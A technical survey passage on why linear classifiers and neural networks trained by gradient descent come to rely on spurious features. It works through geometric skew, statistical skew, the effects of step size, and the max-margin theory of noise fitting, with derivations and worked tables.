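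The share also understates how much the classifier can rely on transport. Each person has exactly one preferred mode, so the other four transport columns add up to -4 for people who use public transport and to -2 for everyone else. Nagarajan and colleagues count these four columns as core features, but together they determine the spurious one. If everyone either drove or took public transport, the two relevant columns would be exact opposites, and the max-margin classifier would give them equal and opposite weights. The public transport column would then account for only half of the effect. This overlap between the columns breaks the condition that core and spurious features be independent given the label. It also lets the "core-only" classifier use public transport, at up to twice the weight norm, so the measured norms may understate how large a norm the classifier would need without that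 information.

Public transport use is a real feature of the people in the data, but its correlation with obesity comes from how the researchers selected the training set. In their image experiments, both the feature and the correlation are artificial.

### Colored lines on CIFAR-10

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for the same failure in neural networks. They drew lines through the middle of CIFAR-10 images, a vertical one in each of the three color channels and a horizontal one in the first channel. Each line could be bright or dark, which gives 16 patterns, and they assigned a different one to each of the ten classes. In training, half of each class's images had that class's pattern, and each of the rest had a random one of the other nine. The classifier was a 20-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers. Its accuracy dropped by at least about 10 percentage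 points when the correlation no longer held.

With a minority group of 50%, the theorem's lower bound is zero if the norm grows like the square root of the sample size, because r is then about 0.71. The bound can be positive if we take only two classes, such as cats and trucks, and keep only the images that have the cat pattern or the truck pattern. In each class, 50% of the images have their own pattern and 5.6% have the other one, so the minority group makes up 10% of this subset. That is small enough for a positive lower bound if the spurious scale is large. A geometric explanation is therefore possible, but the theorem is about linear classifiers and doesn't apply directly to a ResNet.

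Geometric skew may not account for the whole drop. In a separate experiment with the same lines, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet on a control dataset that had neither geometric nor statistical skew, and the network was still somewhat sensitive to the lines. They suspect a further cause specific to how neural networks learn representations.

### Tinted cats and dogs

In the other network experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random, so the tint did not correlate with the label. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish. All the test images were greenish, and accuracy dropped by roughly 20 points or more. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

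Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the failure to a hidden spurious correlation rather than to the unfamiliar color. They made each tinted picture from a single channel, x, of the original. A bluish picture has 0.95x in its blue channel and 0.05x in its green channel, and a greenish picture has the reverse. The two channels sum to x in both cases, so the sum is a core feature. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9x in a bluish picture and -0.9x in a greenish one.

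If a linear rule gives cats a positive score and dogs a negative score when applied to x, then applying it to the difference instead classifies every bluish picture correctly and every greenish one incorrectly. The rule's score on the difference is therefore a spurious feature with a minority group of about 0.1%, even though the tint is unrelated to the animal.

For a linear classifier without an intercept, we can work out how much harm this does. The max-margin classifier is a weighted sum of training points, so if all of them are bluish, it puts 19 times as much weight on the blue channel as on the green one. Recoloring a bluish picture green then multiplies its score by

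(2 × 0.95 × 0.05)/(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.105.

The spurious feature cancels about 90% of the score but does not reverse its sign. With 20 greenish pictures in the training set, a second component of the weights, built only from those pictures, has to make up most of their missing margin. That component also strongly influences the scores of new greenish pictures, and it is likely to be unreliable because it is learned from only 20 examples. In the linear case, the errors would therefore come from this component together with the weakened score. An intercept could add more errors, since one suited to full-strength scores may outweigh scores a tenth as large.

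Nagarajan and colleagues observe that this failure requires a much smaller minority group than the failure caused by an ordinary correlation between color and label. They attribute the difference to the scale of the spurious feature. The color feature takes large values because blue and green images are easy to tell apart. The hidden feature takes smaller values because it has to separate cats from dogs, which is harder.

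In a simpler version with digits, the training digits were brighter in the first of two channels, and the test digits appeared only in the second. Accuracy fell, but control networks trained on digits with no imbalance between the channels were robust to the same change, which supports the account.

### How far a network's weights travel

A neural network has no direct counterpart to the norm a linear classifier needs to fit the training set, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the network's weights moved from their initial values during fitting. For a fully connected network trained on the digits, this distance grew with the number of training images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it kept growing with plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed step size, but leveled off with a shrinking step size and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

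Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the shrinking steps and consider the fixed-step curve the fairer comparison. But in those runs, one pass over a larger dataset takes more steps at a fixed batch size, so the weights may travel farther even if the larger dataset is no harder to fit. Some of these runs also stopped improving at 99% training accuracy, and for them the curve shows the distance after 200 passes. The proxy is consistent with geometric skew in networks but is weak evidence for it.

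Small networks can be much more robust than these examples suggest. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) reports experiments with small networks trained on points from four circular clusters in the plane, where a straight line on the core feature separates the classes. Ordinary training remained robust until about 99% of the points came from the correlated distribution. At 99%, stretching the circles into ellipses changed accuracy by less than 1%.

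Sreekumar and Boddeti contrast this result with the failures of max-margin classifiers, but the two results come from different data. Their clusters are well separated and have no tails. Chaudhuri and colleagues found little skew in large samples of such data, so a max-margin classifier might also have done well. The experiment is better evidence that a strong correlation need not cause a large geometric skew than that networks are immune to such skew.

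### Measurements on pretrained features

The ratio r compares the norm needed to fit the minority group with the norm needed to fit all the data. Measuring it on data with a natural spurious feature would require removing that feature and fitting what remains. In 2020, Nagarajan and colleagues noted that the field had no suitable datasets, because researchers could quantify the spurious feature in synthetic data but often couldn't identify it in realistic data. Benchmarks such as Waterbirds label each image's background, which is enough to identify the minority group but not to separate bird from background within a network's features.

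In a more recent study of a related quantity, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, then fitted linear classifiers to the final-layer features. The MultiNLI task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, and negation words are the spurious feature. On all three datasets, the features varied far more in some directions than in others, and the ordinary classifier aligned with the directions of largest variance. A spurious feature along such a direction would have a large scale, but r could still be close to 1. They also caution that high-variance directions are not always spurious, and suggest that negation words may be an exception.

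In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layer of fine-tuned networks on held-out data and compared each group's smallest margin with its test accuracy. They used the three benchmarks above and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic identities. If a group's smallest margin determined the classifier's accuracy on that group, the two should be highly correlated.

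| Dataset | Correlation of smallest margin with test accuracy, range over groups |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| CivilComments | -0.14 to 0.06 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 |

These results are mostly weak, but they don't refute the theorem. Hill and colleagues computed the smallest margin over correctly classified points only, so a group's misclassified points don't affect it. The theorem also describes the max-margin classifier reached at the end point of training, and the retrained layers stopped well short of that. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the layer's direction had still not converged to the max-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps.

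The balance between groups in the held-out data did predict accuracy on the worst group. Hill and colleagues varied the balance by discarding examples, which changes both how many points each group has and how hard its hardest points are. Geometric skew could therefore explain their result, but the number of points alone could explain it equally well.

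## Statistical skew: why gradient descent is slow to drop the spurious feature

The max-margin classifier depends only on which points are in the training set, but gradient descent is also affected by how often each point occurs. It lowers the total loss over all the training points, so a picture that occurs a thousand times contributes a thousand times as much to the gradient as it would if it occurred once. In the same way, a majority group affects the weights more than a minority group does, even if its pictures are no harder to recognize. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance in numbers a statistical skew. It may partly explain why the balance between groups predicted worst-group accuracy in the experiments of Hill and colleagues.

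The four-point dataset isolates the effect of statistical skew, because its max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature at any correlation below 100%. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 such points with the logistic loss and a step size of 0.001. Although the spurious weight should have shrunk to zero relative to the core weight, its share of the weight norm seemed to level off above zero, and at a higher level when the correlation was stronger.

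### The exact path of the weights

When training starts from zero weights, every point has the same loss and pulls equally hard. The first step therefore goes in the direction of the average input, with each input multiplied by its label. The core coordinate of this average is 1. A share p of the points contributes +B to the spurious coordinate and the rest contribute -B, which makes

pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B.

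With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the spurious weight initially grows 80% as fast as the core weight. Nagarajan and colleagues identify this as the step at which gradient descent picks up the spurious correlation. The gradients shrink as the loss falls, so later steps take exponentially long to remove the spurious weight gained early on.

For B = 1 and the exponential loss, e^(-m) for a point with margin m, the whole course of training has an exact solution. (The exponential and logistic losses are nearly equal once margins are large.) Let the steps be infinitely small, so that the time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The average loss is

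p·e^(-(w_core + w_sp)) + (1-p)·e^(-(w_core - w_sp)),

where the first exponent contains the majority group's margin and the second the minority group's. Following the gradient downhill gives one equation for each margin:

d(w_core + w_sp)/dt = 2p·e^(-(w_core + w_sp))

d(w_core - w_sp)/dt = 2(1-p)·e^(-(w_core - w_sp)).

Neither equation involves the other margin. With B = 1, the majority and minority inputs are perpendicular once multiplied by their labels, so fitting one group does nothing to the other. Starting from zero, the solution is

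w_core + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_core - w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).

The core weight is half the sum of these two logarithms, and the spurious weight is half their difference. For p = 0.9, the weights change as follows.

| Time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious / core | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.0097 |
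| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.171 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 | 0.000001 |

The spurious weight never decreases. It rises towards a limit of ½·ln(p/(1-p)), which is about 1.10 here. (Later lines of the published derivation drop the factor of one half.) Gradient descent makes this weight less important by growing the core weight, which increases only like ln t.

With the logistic loss, the spurious weight peaks at about 1.14 near t = 55 and then drifts down toward 1.10. The ratio at t = 1,000 is 0.173, compared with 0.171 with the other loss, so the choice between the two hardly matters.

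Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand while the ratio only halves. Each further halving requires roughly squaring t. The ratio reaches 0.1 at about t = 10⁵, 0.05 at about 6 × 10⁹, and 0.01 at about 10⁴⁸. Soudry and colleagues had noted the same mismatch for separable data in general. The loss falls like 1/t but the error in direction falls only like 1/log t, so the loss may have to become exponentially small before the classifier is close to max-margin.

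These figures explain the apparent plateau. With a step size of 0.001, reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps. With batches of 32, that is more than 15,000 passes over the 2,048 training points. Halving the ratio again takes about a thousand times longer.

### Copies as a fixed handicap in the margin

The limit of the spurious weight has a simple interpretation. Under the exponential loss, k copies of a point with margin m contribute

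k·e^(-m) = e^(-(m - ln k)),

which is what a single point with margin m - ln k would contribute. To gradient descent, repeating a point k times looks the same as lowering its margin by ln k.

The spurious weight stops changing when the majority and minority groups make equal and opposite contributions to its gradient. At p = 0.9 there are nine majority points for every minority point, so each majority point must contribute a ninth as much as each minority point, which requires its margin to be larger by ln 9 ≈ 2.20. This difference in margins is twice the spurious weight, because the weight adds to the majority margin and subtracts from the minority margin.

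The gap stays fixed while the margins grow without limit, so the max-margin direction doesn't depend on it. In Soudry and colleagues' decomposition, the spurious weight on these four points belongs entirely to the remainder ρ(t).

Only the ratio of the group sizes matters. Gradient descent follows the same path with 90 majority points and 10 minority points as with 9 million and 1 million, so collecting more data in the same proportions does not help. The next table gives the ratio of spurious to core weight for several correlations.

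| Majority share p | Limit of spurious weight | Ratio at t = 1,000 | Ratio at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

When the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label, its weight stays at zero throughout training. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore suggest oversampling the minority group, or using weight decay, which doesn't need group labels.

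### When the leftover weight causes errors

With B = 1, the classifier makes no errors on the four points, because the minority margin, ln(1 + 2(1-p)t), is positive as soon as training begins. It would recognize every cow even if all the cows at test time stood on sand.

The classifier makes errors only on inputs unlike those in the training data, such as inputs with a larger spurious value. If the core value stays at 1, an unusual background flips the prediction once its size exceeds the core weight divided by the spurious weight. For p = 0.9, this threshold is about 5.8 at t = 1,000 and about 12 at t = 1,000,000. Extremely yellow sand might exceed it, but ordinary sand would not. For p = 0.999, the threshold at t = 1,000 is only 1.34.

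A small core value can also cause an error. If the background keeps its training size, the classifier misclassifies a cow on sand whose core value is below 0.17 at the earlier time or 0.08 at the later one. The four-point dataset contains no such cow. But a high-dimensional classifier fitted to real images can easily give new images much smaller core margins than it gives its training images, and a modest weight left on the background may then be enough to change the predicted labels.

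A larger spurious scale in training also causes temporary errors. The first gradient lowers the minority margin whenever (2p-1)B² exceeds 1. For very large B, the spurious weight settles almost at once, and the classifier misclassifies every minority example until the core weight grows enough to outweigh it, at about t = 3.3 for p = 0.9 and about t = 480 for p = 0.999.

### The theorem for easy tasks

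Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to every task that meets their five conditions, with any number of core features. The theorem covers a classifier without an intercept that starts at zero and follows the gradient of the exponential loss in infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set, so every animal picture that occurs against grass also occurs against sand, in the same proportions. This assumption removes the geometric skew, since both groups then require the same weight norm.

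It also makes the proof work. Let E be the average of e^(-m) over the pictures, where m is now the part of the margin that comes from the core features. E is the same for both groups, so it factors out of the gradient:

dw_sp/dt = E·B·(p·e^(-B·w_sp) - (1-p)·e^(B·w_sp)).

The core features affect how fast the spurious weight changes, but its final value depends only on p. The bracket is positive while B·w_sp is below ½·ln(p/(1-p)) and zero at that value, so B·w_sp, which starts at zero, never exceeds it.

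Meanwhile the core part of the score keeps growing. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, its size on each training point eventually lies between ½·ln(1+t) and 2M·ln(1+t), where M is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives to any training point. Dividing one bound by the other shows that, for large t, the background's contribution to the score is at most

ln(p/(1-p)) / ln(1+t)

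times the core contribution. The lower bound is of order

ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1-p)))] / (M·ln(1+t)), with c = 2(2M-1)/B².

Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and fall like 1/ln t, but only the upper bound grows without limit as p approaches 1. The lower bound is also loose. For the four points with B = 1 and p = 0.9, the proof guarantees that B·w_sp reaches about 0.23, but it actually approaches 1.10. For every dataset the theorem covers, the limit of B·w_sp is ½·ln(p/(1-p)), because E falls only about as fast as 1/t, so its integral over time diverges and the spurious weight keeps moving toward that limit.

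The term c matters when the spurious scale B is small. With B = 0.1 instead of 1 on the four points, B·w_sp approaches the same limit, but too slowly to get close to it in practice. When the core weight reaches 13, the spurious feature contributes less than 1% as much to the score as the core feature does, compared with 8% for B = 1.

No ordinary sample of photographs satisfies the identical-groups assumption. A small minority group normally produces both skews at once, and the assumption separates them.

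### Experiments with duplicated images

Duplicating examples can create statistical skew without geometric skew. For their digit experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues took 30,000 MNIST images and added a second channel whose pixels were either all zero or all equal to a constant. Each image appeared once with the channel that agreed with its label and once with the other, giving a control set of 60,000 with no correlation between channel and label. They then added copies of randomly chosen majority images, those whose channel agreed with the label, until the set contained 330,000 images, with ten majority images for every minority image.

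A fully connected network trained on the duplicated set was more vulnerable than one trained on the control set when the second channel's brightness or its relation to the label changed. Neither set has a geometric skew, since copies don't change what it takes to fit the data. If both networks made the same number of passes, they saw each minority image equally often, but the network trained on the duplicated set saw many more majority images and took 5.5 times as many steps. In the linear theory, extra steps reduce reliance on the spurious feature, so they are not an obvious alternative explanation for the greater vulnerability.

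The CIFAR-10 version used the colored lines described earlier. Nagarajan and colleagues made ten versions of each of 5,000 images, one with each line pattern, for a control set of 50,000. They then added 405,000 copies of images whose pattern matched their class, for a total of 455,000. A ResNet trained on the larger set was again less robust than one trained on the control set. Its overall accuracy was also low, as expected with only 5,000 distinct images.

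Nagarajan and colleagues give this set's ratio as 10 to 1, but their counts of 410,000 matching images and 45,000 others make it about 9.1 to 1. The skew between any two patterns is much stronger. On average, a cat picture occurs 82 times as often with the cat pattern as with the truck pattern. The corresponding handicap, ln 82 ≈ 4.4, is nearly twice the ln 10 ≈ 2.3 of the digit experiment, so the sizes of the two experiments' effects are hard to compare. The CIFAR-10 control network was not fully robust either, so only the difference between the two networks is evidence for statistical skew.

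Both experiments use networks, which the theorem does not cover. The obesity data provide a linear test. Nagarajan and colleagues built two training sets of 500 people, each with the same number of distinct people in the majority and minority groups. They repeated majority members to raise that group's share to 75% in one set and 85% in the other. They then trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss for up to 10,000 passes, far longer than it took to fit every training point. The weight on the public transport column moved slowly toward its final value, close to zero, and more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

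With a step size of 0.01 and batches of 32, those 10,000 passes amount to roughly t = 1,600. At that time, the four-point formula gives ratios of about 0.08 and 0.12 for the two shares, in the same order as the experiment. Equal numbers of distinct people may not be equally hard to classify, so a small geometric skew may remain. The weight also kept declining long after the classifier had fitted the training data. This is cleaner evidence of statistical skew, because a purely geometric account would not predict the decline from the final classifier alone.

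### Normalized gradients

Gradients fade as the loss falls, so normalized gradient descent compensates by dividing each gradient by the current loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that, with a step size of 1/√(t+1), the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of log t/√t, where t now counts steps. Wang, Min and Wu (2023), in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling*, credit Ji and Telgarsky with improving this to 1/t in 2021 by using a constant step size. They also list methods with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step.

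| Method | Remaining error after t steps | Error in |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1/log t | direction |
| Normalized, shrinking steps | log t/√t | margin |
| Normalized, constant steps | 1/t | direction |
| With momentum | 1/t² | margin |
| Normalized, with periodic rescaling | exponentially small in t | direction and margin |

In the four-point example, every core value equals the label, so the gradient for the core weight has the same magnitude as the loss, and dividing it by the loss leaves 1. With a step size of 1, the core weight therefore grows by 1 per step. After 110 steps, the core weight is 110 and the spurious weight is 1.10, so the ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.01. Plain gradient descent reaches that ratio at t = 10⁴⁸.

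But the spurious weight is still 1.10. Normalization moves the classifier faster along much the same path. Wang and colleagues prove this for a dataset of three points that, apart from its scale, is the four-point dataset with p = 2/3. Two of the points coincide once multiplied by their labels, and the third is the exception. Under normalized gradient descent, the spurious weight stays in a band around the value where B·w_sp = ½·ln 2, which is again ½·ln(p/(1-p)), while the total weight norm grows in proportion to the number of steps.

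Progressive rescaling pushes the spurious weight down by occasionally multiplying all the weights by a factor greater than 1. The predictions don't change, but the spurious weight is now above its resting value, so the next gradient step reduces it. In the example, doubling the weights raises the spurious weight from 1.10 to 2.20, and one normalized step of size 1 then lowers it to 1.40. Repeating this makes the error in the weight vector's direction fall exponentially.

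Wang and colleagues also prove that plain gradient descent cannot converge faster than 1/log t on a broad class of datasets. One of their conditions is that the average of the nearest points, each multiplied by its label, differs from the max-margin direction scaled to the length of the margin. On the four points, the average is (1, (2p-1)B) and the scaled max-margin direction is (1, 0), so this condition for the slow rate holds exactly when the data are statistically skewed, meaning p is not one half.

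All of these methods speed up convergence to the max-margin classifier, which helps only if that classifier ignores the spurious feature. In the earlier worked example of geometric skew, normalized gradients would only reach the max-margin ratio of 0.82/1.82 ≈ 0.45 sooner and stay there.

### Large step sizes

Another way to speed up training is to take larger steps, even ones so large that the loss oscillates before it settles. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that with the logistic loss any constant step size eventually leads to the max-margin direction, under mild conditions on the data. The part of the weight vector along that direction grows like log t, while the perpendicular part converges to a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the step size. On the four points, the perpendicular part is the spurious weight, so it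 converges to ½·ln(p/(1-p))/B, the same limit as with small steps.

Large steps can greatly delay the decline of the spurious feature's relative weight, though. Take p = 0.9, B = 1 and a step size of 100. The first step gives the majority group a margin of 90 and the minority group a margin of 10, so the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is 0.8. The model now classifies every point correctly with near certainty, so the gradients almost vanish. After a million steps the ratio is still 0.69, compared with 0.083 for a step size of 1. Reducing the spurious weight to its limit takes on the order of 10³⁷ steps. The theorem of Wu and colleagues allows for such delays, since its constants may grow exponentially with the step size.

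This is not visible in the loss, which is already below five millionths after that single large step. Training with small steps reaches the same loss at about t = 220,000, when the ratio is 0.09.

Tyurin (2024), in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*, describes how gradient descent turns into a batch version of the perceptron as the step size goes to infinity. The perceptron updates the weights only on misclassified points. On the four points with B = 1, the batch version classifies every point correctly after one step, so it stops with a ratio of 2p-1. Tyurin remarks that the perceptron generally doesn't return the max-margin classifier, and suspects that larger steps slow the approach to it. The example with a step size of 100 supports this.

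Most recent results on large steps concern the loss. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that large, adaptive steps make the loss arbitrarily small within 1/γ² steps, where γ is the largest possible distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that a constant step size of 1/ε reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) extends the link with the perceptron to more than two classes. None of these guarantees limits the spurious weight, as the single large step on the four points shows. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) also lists methods that speed up margin convergence separately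 from methods that reduce the loss faster.

A gradually increasing step size may work better. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple schedule of this kind makes the loss fall exponentially without the unstable phase. This theorem is also about the loss, but if the steps stay small enough for the weights to follow the smooth path on the four points, an exponentially falling loss means that the core weight grows in proportion to the number of steps. The ratio would then fall as fast as it does with normalized gradients.

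### Large steps when the minority group is misclassified

Gradient descent with large steps behaves differently if the first step misclassifies the minority group. Let B = 2 and p = 0.9, and measure the weights in units of a very large step size. The first step gives a core weight of 0.5 and a spurious weight of 0.8, so the minority margin is 0.5 - 1.6 = -1.1. After that, only minority points affect the weights. Each step adds 0.1 to the core weight and subtracts 0.2 from the spurious weight, and after three of these steps all four points are classified correctly. The spurious weight has then dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, and it stays there because gradient descent with steps this large acts like the perceptron, which stops updating once nothing is misclassified.

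If exceptions are very rare, these corrections take a long time. Tyurin's worst case is a dataset of n points with a single exception, in which the spurious value is twice the core value. The batch perceptron needs a number of steps proportional to n to classify the exception correctly. Dividing the gradient by the average probability of error fixes this. With a step size of 100, normalized gradient descent separated the data in 2 steps, while ordinary gradient descent took 308. On an imbalanced set of clothing images, they took 311 and 538 steps, and on the balanced version the normalized method was slightly slower. These counts run to the first perfect fit, so they measure how soon the exceptions are classified correctly, not how much spurious weight is left.

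Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger step sizes reduced neural networks' reliance on spurious features. On several image datasets where 2.5% or 10% of the training images broke the correlation, networks trained with larger steps were more accurate on test sets without the correlation. Larger steps also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

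Barsbey and colleagues' explanation resembles the example with B = 2. A network learns the simple spurious feature first and misclassifies the minority group. Large steps make the network's scores large, so it is confidently wrong about those images, and their loss dominates the gradient. With small steps, their loss has less influence, and the network can keep the spurious feature and memorize the exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues report that the minority images' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with test accuracy. Step size influences both quantities, so the correlation alone does not prove that one causes the other, but it fits the linear case, where large steps cut the spurious weight only while the minority group was misclassified.

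## A large spurious feature combined with fitted noise

In the four-point dataset, a single cow on sand brings the spurious weight to zero, because the background lowers the margin for that picture and only the core feature can make up the loss. Real pictures also contain thousands of details unrelated to the animal or the type of background, such as the exact pattern of leaves and shadows, and a classifier can use them to fit individual training pictures. Puli and colleagues added such details to the four-point dataset.

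Each input now has d coordinates: the original core coordinate, the original spurious coordinate of size B, and d - 2 noise coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The training set has n points, k of which belong to the minority group.

A weight of 1 on the core coordinate still gives every training point a margin of 1. But if B and d are large enough, the max-margin classifier hardly uses the core coordinate. It fits the majority group with the spurious coordinate and each minority point with that point's own noise.

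### How noise fits the exceptions

One choice of noise weights is a small multiple γ of the sum of the k minority points' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This raises the margin of each minority point by about γd, because the sum includes the point's own noise vector, whose squared length is about d. For a majority point, the sum contains only unrelated vectors. Its inner product with the point's noise averages zero and has a typical size of √(kd), so the margin shifts up or down by about γ√(kd).

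The gain in margin on minority points therefore grows in proportion to d, while the disturbance to majority points grows only in proportion to √d. For example, if k = 20, d = 20,000 and γ = 0.0001, the margin of every minority point increases by about 2, while that of a typical majority point changes by only 0.06.

To see what this costs, treat the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular, each with squared length d. Let the core weight be u. The spurious coordinate has to supply the remaining 1 - u for the majority group, and it takes the same amount from the minority group. The noise must therefore add 2(1 - u) to each minority margin. The squared norm is

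u² + c·(1 - u)², where c = 4k/d + 1/B².

The term 4k/d comes from fitting the minority points with noise, and 1/B² comes from the spurious weight. The expression is smallest at u = c/(1 + c). With k = 20, d = 20,000 and B = 50, c is 0.0044, so the core weight is about 0.004 and the spurious coordinate contributes about 0.996. The squared norm is 0.0044, compared with 1 for the core-only classifier.

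All the training points have a margin of 1, but a new cow on sand has a margin of about 0.004 - 0.996 = -0.99. The new picture's noise is unrelated to the noise the classifier fitted and moves the margin by only about 0.06, so the classifier labels practically every such cow a camel. In the earlier worked example of geometric skew, only new minority pictures with small core values were at risk of being misclassified.

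### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes this argument rigorous. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for every n > N₀, if

- 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), and
- B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 - 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier has B·w_sp > w_core. On new minority points the classifier is then right at most half the time, because the average margin is w_core - B·w_sp, which is negative, and the noise is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it.

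The proof compares two norms. A classifier with no core weight needs a squared norm of roughly 4k/d + 1/B², as above. Now take any separating classifier with B·w_sp ≤ w_core and average its margins over all k minority points and 9k majority points. The average is

w_core + 0.8·B·w_sp + the contribution of the averaged noise,

which is at most 1.8·w_core plus the noise contribution. Averaging 10k noise vectors leaves a vector of squared length about d/(10k). Since the average margin must be at least 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a squared norm of at least about 1/(3.24 + d/(10k)). (Puli and colleagues reach nearly the same bound through duality.) When d is much larger than k, this is close to 10k/d, which exceeds 4k/d. In the example, the two squared norms are 0.0097 and 0.0044.

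This argument explains the conditions on k, B and d. The averaging step requires 9k majority points, so k must be less than n/10. The scale B must be large enough that 1/B² is smaller than the gap between 4k/d and 10k/d. The dimension d must be large enough that the noise weights don't push any of the n majority points below the required margin.

C₂ is about 0.69, but the proof sets C₁ to 2G⁴/(cC²), where G⁴ = 64/9, c = 1/(2e)² and C ≈ 0.0087, which makes C₁ about 5.6 million. With 1,000 training points and a single exception, the theorem requires about 45 million coordinates, so it doesn't cover the example with d = 20,000. The true requirement is surely far smaller. The largest of n normal disturbances is about √(2 log n) times the typical one, which suggests that d only needs to exceed roughly 8k·log n, or about 1,100 in the example.

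If we count the noise coordinates as core features, they satisfy the five conditions for an easy task, because their distribution never changes and doesn't depend on the background. The geometric-skew theorem therefore applies here too. In the example with n = 1,000, fitting all the points without the spurious coordinate requires a norm of about 0.22, and fitting the minority group alone requires about 0.03, so r ≈ 0.14 and the lower bound on B·w_sp is about 0.7. In this sense fitted noise is one source of geometric skew. Puli and colleagues object that the earlier theorem groups the core feature with the noise and so can't be used to determine when a positive spurious weight makes accuracy worse than chance. Their own theorem compares the spurious weight directly with the weight on the core coordinate.

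### Fewer parameters than data points

Puli and colleagues show, as a corollary of Theorem 1, that the failure can occur without overparameterization (having more parameters than training points). If d = τn for some τ below 1, and B is large enough, then B·w_sp > w_core whenever k is smaller than both n/10 and τn/(C₁·log 3n).

With the constant from the proof, the corollary requires about 110 million training points, and at that size it allows only one exception. The permitted minority share shrinks as n grows, so the corollary does not cover a fixed share such as 10% in large samples. It proves that the failure can occur with d < n, but does not show how common it is.

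The core coordinate adds the same amount, u, to every training point's margin, so the other coordinates must supply the remaining 1 - u at every point. The formula u = c/(1 + c) is therefore exact, even without assuming perpendicular noise, if c is the smallest squared norm that gives every training point a margin of at least 1 without the core coordinate. If the spurious and noise coordinates cannot separate the data, c is infinite and the core weight is 1. The max-margin classifier thus uses the other coordinates exactly when they could separate the training data without the core coordinate.

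For normal noise and large samples, a standard formula determines when that happens. Let q be the minority share, ν the norm of the noise weights, s = B·w_sp, and Z a standard normal variable. Every point can have a margin of 1 without the core coordinate when

(1 - q)·E[max(0, (1 - s)/ν - Z)²] + q·E[max(0, (1 + s)/ν - Z)²] ≤ (d - 2)/n.

Letting ν grow without limit gives the smallest number of noise coordinates that can work.

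| Minority share | Noise coordinates needed per 1,000 training points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 10% | 256 |
| 1% | 52 |
| 0.1% | 8 |

The max-margin classifier gives the spurious coordinate zero weight below these thresholds, no matter how large B is, and some weight above them, though not necessarily much. The next table shows the max-margin classifier for n = 1,000 and B = 10, calculated with the same formula.

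| Minority points | d | Core weight | B × spurious weight | Accuracy on new minority points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 100% |
| 100 | 800 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 46% |
| 10 | 900 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 0% |

The last row confirms the corollary's point at a realistic size. With 900 weights, 1,000 training points and 10 exceptions, the max-margin classifier misclassifies nearly every new minority point.

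### The simulation and its limit

Puli and colleagues illustrate their account by training a linear model with the logistic loss on 1,000 simulated points, with d = 300, B = 10 and a correlation of 90%. They tested it on data in which the spurious coordinate agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes over the training data, the model classified every training point correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It correctly classified roughly 90% of the majority points in the test set and 30% of the minority points.

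This simulation does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The scale is large enough, since C₂·√(d/k) is only about 1.2. But the expected minority size is 100, at the limit of n/10, and 300 coordinates are millions of times too few for the proof. The perpendicular approximation doesn't predict the failure either. It gives c ≈ 1.34 and a core weight of 0.57, larger than the spurious contribution of 0.43. It also overstates how easily the classifier can use noise to fit the examples, because 1,000 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 298 dimensions.

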